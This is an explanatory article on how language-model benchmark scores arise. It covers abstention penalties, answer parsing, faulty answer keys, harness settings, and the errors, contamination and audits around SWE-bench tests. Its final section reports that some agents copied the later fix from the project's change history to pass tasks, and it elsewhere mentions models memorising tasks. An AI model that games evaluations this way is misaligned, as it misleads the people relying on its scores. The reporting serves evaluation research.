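Many users would want a much higher threshold than 80%. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes for the 27-hour model. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one short task in 50 were impossible because of a setup error, even a perfect model would score only 98% on the short tasks.

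An 80% horizon also doesn't mean that a model will succeed four times out of five on any particular task of that length. The horizon alone doesn't show how many tasks the model handles consistently and how many it solves only some of the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass@1 on these tasks was therefore about 50%. With enough attempts, its pass@k would approach two-thirds and its pass^k would approach one-third.

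### When a model may decline to answer

A model can also say that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks score this as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that even a wild guess therefore has a higher expected score. A developer who trains a model to do well on such benchmarks will tend to get one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a simple remedy, which some school exams have long used. The evaluator picks a confidence target t and tells the model about it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is:

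c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering pays only above the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. The guessing model answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The cautious model gets 52 right and 8 wrong, and declines the other 40.

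| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence target | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 60 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 28 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −20 |

The guessing model leads by 8 points on plain accuracy. A penalty of just a quarter of a point per wrong answer eliminates that lead, and a one-point penalty puts the cautious model ahead by 24. So the accuracy ranking holds only for someone who thinks a wrong answer is hardly worse than no answer. At the highest penalty, even the cautious model would have scored higher by declining every question, because only 87% of its answers were right.

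These figures assume that both models behave the same way whatever the penalty. A model told about a 9-point penalty might decline to answer much more often, so it matters whether the model knows the target. If an evaluator adds the penalty afterwards to responses given under ordinary instructions, the result shows how cautious the model is by default. That is useful to know for a product whose users will never mention a confidence target, but it is an unfair test of how well the model can judge its own knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that with explicit targets, a single model might be the best at every target.

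Developers can also adjust a model's default caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR and varied its size. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A gap of a few accuracy points between two models may therefore come from how their developers set this reward and have little to do with what the models know.

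Some current benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one, the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, as a component of the company's main index. Under the test's original 2025 rule, a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining left the score unchanged. This is the 1-point penalty in the table, so the cautious model would rank first under this rule, although it ranks second on plain accuracy. Any single penalty will be wrong for some users, but a benchmark that publishes the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers lets users apply their own.

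The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it does compared with the benefit of a right one. Suppose that a correctly processed invoice saves a clerk 5 minutes, a declined one saves nothing, and a wrong payment takes 45 minutes to fix. A wrong answer then wastes nine times as much time as a right one saves. On 100 invoices, the guessing model would add a net 25 hours of work. The cautious model would save 260 minutes but lose 360, so the clerk would still be better off doing the invoices by hand. An instruction to answer only when at least 90% sure would change that if it made the model decline enough of the eight invoices it got wrong.

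## Answer keys, answer formats and test settings

Many benchmarks use questions with one right answer and an answer key, but the harness can still misread a correct response, as it did with the pens. These mistakes lower some models' scores more than others because they depend on how a model presents its answers, which varies with how its developer trained it.

### Ways to read an answer

A harness can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without having it write anything. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the harness can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as the answer. It can also compare the probabilities of the options' full text, either after showing the model all the options or, as *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) describes, after showing it one at a time. With full text, the answer can depend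 on how the harness accounts for length. If each token of a three-token option has a probability of 0.5 and each token of a ten-token option has a probability of 0.8, the short option has the higher total probability, 0.125 to 0.107, but the long one has the higher average per token.

Comparing probabilities also gives the model no chance to reason before it answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, Qwen3.6 scored 86% when it wrote out its answers and 59% when the harness compared option probabilities. Gemma-4 scored 46% with written answers and 87% with probabilities, so the choice of method reverses which model ranks higher.

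If the model writes its answer, the simplest grader looks for a pattern such as "Answer:" and checks whether the text after it matches the key character by character. Even when it finds the answer, it marks 0.5 wrong if the key is 1/2. Computer algebra software can avoid this by converting both answers to mathematical expressions and testing whether they are equal. But a grader that checks only equality can pass a model that hasn't done the task. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, a model can pass by copying the expression, because it equals the key, (x − 1)².

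When answers are written in words, a second language model can compare them with the answer key. Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini this way for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. It notes that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number must be.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) used three methods to grade the same responses from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered all 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark eight times.

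| How the grader read the answers | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, text must match | 18.6% | 35.1% |
| "Answer:" line or boxed answer, text must match | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Algebraic equivalence | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had been trained to put its final answer in a box and often did so without including the requested line. The larger model leads by 16 points under the first method and trails by 6 and 2 points under the other two.

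Marking a model wrong for ignoring a format instruction is fair if a program will have to read the "Answer:" line, but it's a poor way to measure mathematics. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they studied was meant to measure compliance with a format.

### Two corrections to a leaderboard

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, traced the discrepancy in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* to differences in how three programs scored the same questions. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford's HELM marked a model correct only if the right letter was its most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit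 research lab, compared the probabilities of whole answers, both letter and text.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by about 7 points in the first two columns and loses by 4 in the third. Falcon 7B does little better than guessing when it has to choose a letter, but beats LLaMA 7B when the harness scores whole answers. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to match the original code. Similar discrepancies continued elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that outside researchers measured 65.2% for Google's Gemini, while Google reported 71.8%, both with five worked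 examples in the prompt.

The leaderboard's mathematics test accepted an answer only if it appeared in a prescribed closing sentence. In October 2024, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model's score was so low, and the staff replied that correct answers in another format didn't count. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company then rescored all 3,751 models with a grader that recognises more formats and checks algebraic equivalence.

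With the new grader, models were credited with solving 61 more of the 1,324 problems on average, a gain of 4.7 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old grader couldn't parse. Some models rose 200 places or more. The top four on the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tests, stayed the same.

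### Choosing an answer or producing one

Multiple choice avoids most of these formatting problems, but it tests something slightly different from ordinary use, where a model rarely gets a list of answers that includes the right one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten gets 10%. A language model had written many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, which may have made them easier to spot. These scores show that the options contain clues to the right answer, but they don't prove that models use those clues when they can see the question.

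Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the multiple-choice options and having a second model check whether the free answer matches the key. They tested this on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program could check free answers reliably. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 when judging correctness without it. Multiple choice reached 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option on problems they couldn't solve without the options.

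On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without seeing the answer options. Some models built for chat, such as GPT-4.1 nano, moved up in the rankings, while several open models moved down. So part of the gap between two models on a multiple-choice test may come from how well each eliminates wrong options.

Answer matching works only if a question has one right answer and makes sense without its options. More than half of the questions didn't meet those conditions, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. The researchers didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several at once.

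Rigid answer reading also accounts for much of the evidence that rewording a prompt can change a model's score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions under 12 differently worded templates. When the harness compared option probabilities on ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when Gemma-2 wrote its answers and a model judge compared them with the key. The same change raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, where the ordinary grader already checked algebraic equivalence, the correlation was 0.96 with either grader.

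On the multiple-choice tests, this comparison introduced the judge and also had the models write answers, which they hadn't done before, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge. Some sensitivity to wording is also real. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to a sample of GPQA-Diamond questions, they reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions.

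### How one setting can move a score by 80 points

The largest effects in this literature come from Berriche and colleagues, who audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them. They divided each benchmark into five stages: the dataset, the prompt, generation, answer reading and scoring, and the final averaging. For each stage, they compared the published description with the released code and, where possible, changed one setting while keeping the rest fixed. They tested scoring changes by regrading stored responses, so nothing else could vary, but had to generate new responses when they changed the prompt or generation settings.

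They found 15 kinds of fault. RedSage-Bench cut off responses at the first line break, which came during Qwen3.6's reasoning, before it had answered. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16, so every request failed. Its score of 0.3% came from stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. One task in CTI-Bench excluded unreadable responses from its average. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 responses lowers its score to 0.2%.

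Faults this large are probably the least dangerous, since anyone who read a few responses would notice them. They are also rare, and the first two each affected only one of the ten models. The choice between option probabilities and written answers changed the scores of the eight models it affected by a median of 2.8 points, which can decide a close ranking without looking suspicious.

The team then reran every benchmark under one harness with consistent settings. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's 100 computer security questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, and all four models that specialised in cybersecurity dropped in rank. A buyer who had chosen one of those four for its original rank might have paid extra for a result that depended on the harness. The new rankings aren't definitive either,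 because the common harness reflects its makers' choices, including the use of a language model to read the answers.

### When the key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, a benchmark will mark some answers incorrectly even when the grader reads every answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI from experts' questions, is a well-known example. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. After their own expert review, the exam's makers put the figure at about 18%. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, an element that has existed only for fractions of a second in laboratories and would probably be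 a solid.

The exam included only questions that leading models had failed, and this kind of filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 70% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 285 sound questions that the models failed. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, provided no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of questions with wrong keys then rises from 5% to about 15%.

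Wrong answer keys shrink the gap between good models. If 18% of keys are wrong and no model matches them, models that can correctly answer 90% and 80% of the questions will score about 74% and 66%. A model can score above 82% only by matching some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them in training.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses it in its main index and now lists the original exam among its legacy tests. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on the original doesn't show that a model has improved, because the questions and the number of wrong answer keys have changed.

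Wrong answer keys are difficult to find. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the key, then had an automated checker search for evidence on 998 of them. The checker confirmed an error in 24% and found the key correct in 65%. Deleting every flagged question would have removed far more questions with correct keys than with wrong ones, and favoured models that share the majority's mistakes.

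### Prompts, scaffolds and hosting services

Changing the prompt may have little effect with a recent reasoning model and a simple test. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks each token). Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant with only 198 questions, and repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much.

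Smaller models can be more sensitive to test settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8. Some of this variation was chance, since two of the three tests had only 30 and 40 problems.

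For agents, the scaffold matters much more than the wording. On SWE-bench Verified, which has agents fix real software bugs and runs tests on their fixes, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Changing the scaffold can therefore move a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

The service that hosts the model can have an even larger effect. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites Epoch AI charts in which GLM-4.6, an open model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some services and below 40% through others. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in that experiment, which it normally avoids, so much of the gap reflects overloaded or faulty services. One service ignored gpt-oss's reasoning-effort setting, so the model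 performed the same at all three levels.

### Training gains that began with a low baseline

A claim that training improved a model is also a comparison between the model before and after training. If the harness parses the earlier model's answers incorrectly, training can appear to have taught mathematics when it mostly taught an answer format.

In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which made its responses much shorter and also led it to write its answers more plainly. On MATH-500, training appears to raise accuracy by 66 points if the grader checks only the "Answer:" line and by 8 if it also checks boxed answers, but to lower it by 3 under algebraic equivalence. The algebraic equivalence grader missed some answers that the trained model gave without a box. When answers were accepted with or without a box, the trained model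 scored about 96%, within a point of the original model, so training had barely changed accuracy.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several published models trained with reinforcement learning, using the same framework and settings suited to each model. The makers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over a small DeepSeek model. The retest found no significant improvement: the DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, and the three Open-RS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, did improve on it, scoring 37.0%. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76% and 80% on MATH-500, although Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

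Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baseline scores in seven popular 2025 reinforcement learning papers against official or standardised results, and found that most of the baselines were far too low. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. It put the model's score before this training at about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gain would be only about 6 points.

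The true gain wasn't necessarily 6 points, because a better harness might have raised the trained model's score as well. Nobody could check this without the model's weights. Still, a paper that underestimates its baseline by 15 points can't show how much its method added. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves open what caused the gain. Random rewards may have strengthened a useful habit of reasoning in code, or the model may have seen the problems before.

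The two models may also have had unequal chances to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reported gains come partly from real improvement and partly from giving the trained model a larger computing budget. Training can also raise plain accuracy by making a model answer confidently where it previously abstained.

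### What two models must share

Before comparing two scores, an evaluator should check that both models faced the same questions and the same version of the answer key, with the same worked examples, tools, web access and number of attempts. The rules for reading and matching answers must also be the same, including any model used to match answers and its prompt. Blank responses and failed requests must be treated the same way too, because if they are left out of the score, a model could get 100% by answering only two questions correctly. Evaluators who keep the raw responses can regrade both models if someone later finds a fault in the grader.

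Some settings should differ between models, however, because a shared value can handicap one of them. A limit of 4,000 tokens may be ample for a model that answers briefly but cut off one that reasons at length. If the aim is to compare ability, the limit should be high enough that neither model often reaches it, and the cost should be reported alongside the score. Each model also needs the message format it was trained on and a service that runs it properly. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks.

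One argument for tuning the whole harness for each model is that a shared harness is rarely neutral, since its makers probably developed it with particular models. Another is that real users will adapt their prompts and tools to whichever model they choose. However, Epoch AI warns that tuning can turn into optimising for the benchmark itself, and the developer with the most time to tune may get the best score. Limiting every model to the same amount of tuning, and tuning on questions that don't count towards the score, would reduce both problems.

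Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models. It recommends testing with leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current systems can do. A company that plans to buy a coding product should likewise test each model in the product it would use.

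## Grading code with automated tests

The pens question has one right answer, but a programming task can have thousands, because very different programs can do the same job. Code graders therefore run the program against tests. Each test is a short piece of code that gives the program a chosen input and fails if the result differs from the expected one.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the public records of 12 popular Python projects hosted on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs or request features by opening issues. Developers then propose code changes, called pull requests, and often add tests for them. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

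The researchers then ran the tests before and after applying the developer's fix. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the fix and passed after it, check whether a patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. The researchers dropped any task that had no fail-to-pass test.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, an average of 438,000 lines of code. The model writes a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing either set of tests. The harness applies the patch, runs both sets and counts the task as solved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix gets no credit under this rule.

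Tasks have a median of 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether a model is judged to have fixed the bug usually depends on a single test. The developer wrote that test to check a particular fix they already understood. It may therefore reject a correct patch that works differently, or accept a wrong one.

### How grader errors change a gap

Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves. Let f be the false-fail rate, the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and g the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong patches that they accept. The passes then consist of the correct patches that survive the tests plus the wrong ones that slip through:

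observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

This is the same as g + p(1 − f − g). If two models have the same f and g, the first g cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − f − g)

If the tests fail 20% of correct solutions and pass 10% of incorrect ones, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7 in the measured scores. The better model still ranks first as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

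If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can reverse.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really solved (p) | 60% | 55% |
| Correct patches rejected (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong patches accepted (g) | 5% | 10% |
| Passes from correct patches | 48% | 52% |
| Passes from wrong patches | 2% | 4.5% |
| Observed score | 50% | 57% |

Model A is actually 5 points better but scores 7 points lower. The tests' error rates could differ this much between models for ordinary reasons. A model that imitates a project's conventions, or that saw the original fix in training, will more often choose the function names the tests require. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may write more patches that handle only the obvious cases.

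### Correct patches that fail

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid fixes, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained in August 2024. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software developers and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that 82 of the tasks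 (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

In 49 of the tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool in the project pylint read Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the test file imports by name. If a model fixes the problem but names its function something else, the test file crashes before any test can run. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for building such benchmarks automatically, advises leaving out tasks whose tests can't run until the fix is in place, because such tasks can understate a model's ability.

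In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the description left out. A pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks (5.1%) had other flaws.

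Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That estimate covers the whole benchmark, whereas OpenAI's 59.4% covers only tasks that were hard for one model. The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

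Brand and Denain also examined failures. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Including tasks that only one or two agents had solved, at the same rate, raises the estimate to 10%. Both estimates assume that the tasks most agents solved have no flaws.

The samples explain only part of the difference. Tasks that all five agents failed should, if anything, include more impossible ones than tasks that o3 solved some of the time, yet Brand and Denain found a lower rate of flaws. The most likely reason is that OpenAI reviewed its tasks more thoroughly. It had at least six engineers examine each task and followed up if any one of them flagged a problem. Neither team drew a random sample of all 500 tasks, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for the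 benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives Epoch's estimate of 5% to 10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### What models remembered

OpenAI's audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct detail that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them through a lucky guess at a natural name.

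To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and the tests, and GPT-5 could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. One model judge rated how much each reply revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, a second model judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

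Each of the three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the developer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in the fix for another task and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited details of the description and the corrected line of code. These examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks before, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can use the examples to correct the gap between two models' scores.

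Memorization is especially helpful when a test is unfair, because a model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" will pass where an equally able model that chose another name will fail. In the formula, f is lower for the model with more exposure, so the ranking partly reflects what each developer's training data contained. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

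### The replacement

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and less exposed to contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 public, 858 held back to check for overfitting, and 276 from the private code of start-ups. The public projects carry copyleft licences, which the researchers expected to discourage companies from training on them. The developers' fixes average 107 lines across four files.

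The team also tried to keep the tests from rejecting valid solutions. For each task, people wrote a list of requirements based on the tests, such as the exact wording of an error message, and specified the names of functions where the tests depended on them. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The gap between the models shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, which is one or two tasks out of 731. The researchers attribute the drop in scores to tests rejecting valid solutions. Part of it probably occurred because the requirements also describe what to build, so removing them made the tasks harder.

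The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

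In one review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task independently before looking at the automated analysis.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests too weak as the main problem | 4.1% | 9.4% |

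The engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers also more often gave a task several labels. The agents could check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity, which may have made them more lenient. The audit can't show which review was more accurate, and both would have missed any broken task that the filter didn't flag. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

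If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because their tests were weak or because it guessed, remembered or found what they required. Broken tasks may therefore affect some models' scores more than others. Checking whether one model is still ahead without them would require comparing the models on the sound tasks alone. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, and argues that every leaderboard should include the results of such audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

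Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, has tried to measure both error rates. According to goargulaainews.web.app (2026), it found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If these are the f and g of the formula, and are the same for every model, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as just under 7. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and its figures come from a sample of solutions.

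### Wrong patches that pass

When an audit starts from tasks that models failed, the grading errors it finds will mostly be correct patches that the tests rejected. Finding wrong patches that passed requires rechecking the passes, usually by adding stronger tests.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, from an average of about 10 per exercise to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each exercise, and a program altered them to make many more. The researchers compared the output of each model's code with that of a reference solution. One exercise asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then put them into a structure that doesn't preserve order, and the original tests missed the mistake.

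The last column of the table below lists estimates of g, calculated by applying the formula to their results. Each estimate treats the stronger tests as correct and divides the model's drop by the share of exercises it failed under those tests.

| Model | Original tests | Stronger tests | Wrong programs the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 27% |
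| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 13% |

With stronger tests, Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from 2 points behind ChatGPT to almost 4 ahead, because far fewer of its wrong programs had passed the weak tests. About half of GPT-4's wrong programs had passed them. That may be because a strong model's remaining errors tend to involve unusual inputs, which a handful of tests rarely covers. If so, weak tests will miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

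Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets.

SWE-bench's tests are harder to strengthen because each one has to work inside a large project. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on the developers' fixes and on agents' passing patches, and reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found inadequate tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test used inputs that both had missing values, so it passed a patch that raised an error when only one input had them.

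They also found that the harness often misread the tests' output. If a test's log ran over two lines, the harness could record a comment as the test's name. More than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had such errors in their test lists. Correcting the lists and adding the new tests exposed 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes, and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led by 55.0% to 54.2%, but both agents scored 53.6% after the corrections. Most of the leading agents lost only about a percentage point, so the corrections mainly changed the order of agents with similar scores.

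Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *SWE-ABS*. They generated tests for the code around each fix, then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected nearly 20% of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second-place agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on a sample from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, so the harder tasks didn't have better tests.

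Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developer's own fix, and they corrected those tests. Some of the remaining tests are debatable. In one Django task, the developer's fix converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, while the new one uses other kinds of value, such as a number, and rejects 25 patches that skip the conversion. Reviewers could disagree about whether those patches are incomplete or the new test is too broad, since the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. The 20% figure therefore depends on how many cases a patch should handle that the issue doesn't mention. The project's maintainers might refuse to merge even a patch that handles every case.

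### Answers in a project's history

In some versions of these benchmarks, the agent's copy of the project included the history of code changes, with the later fix in it, and some agents found the fix there and copied it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had found this on SWE-Bench Pro. The tests correctly pass a copied patch because it works, but passing doesn't show that the model could have fixed the bug itself.

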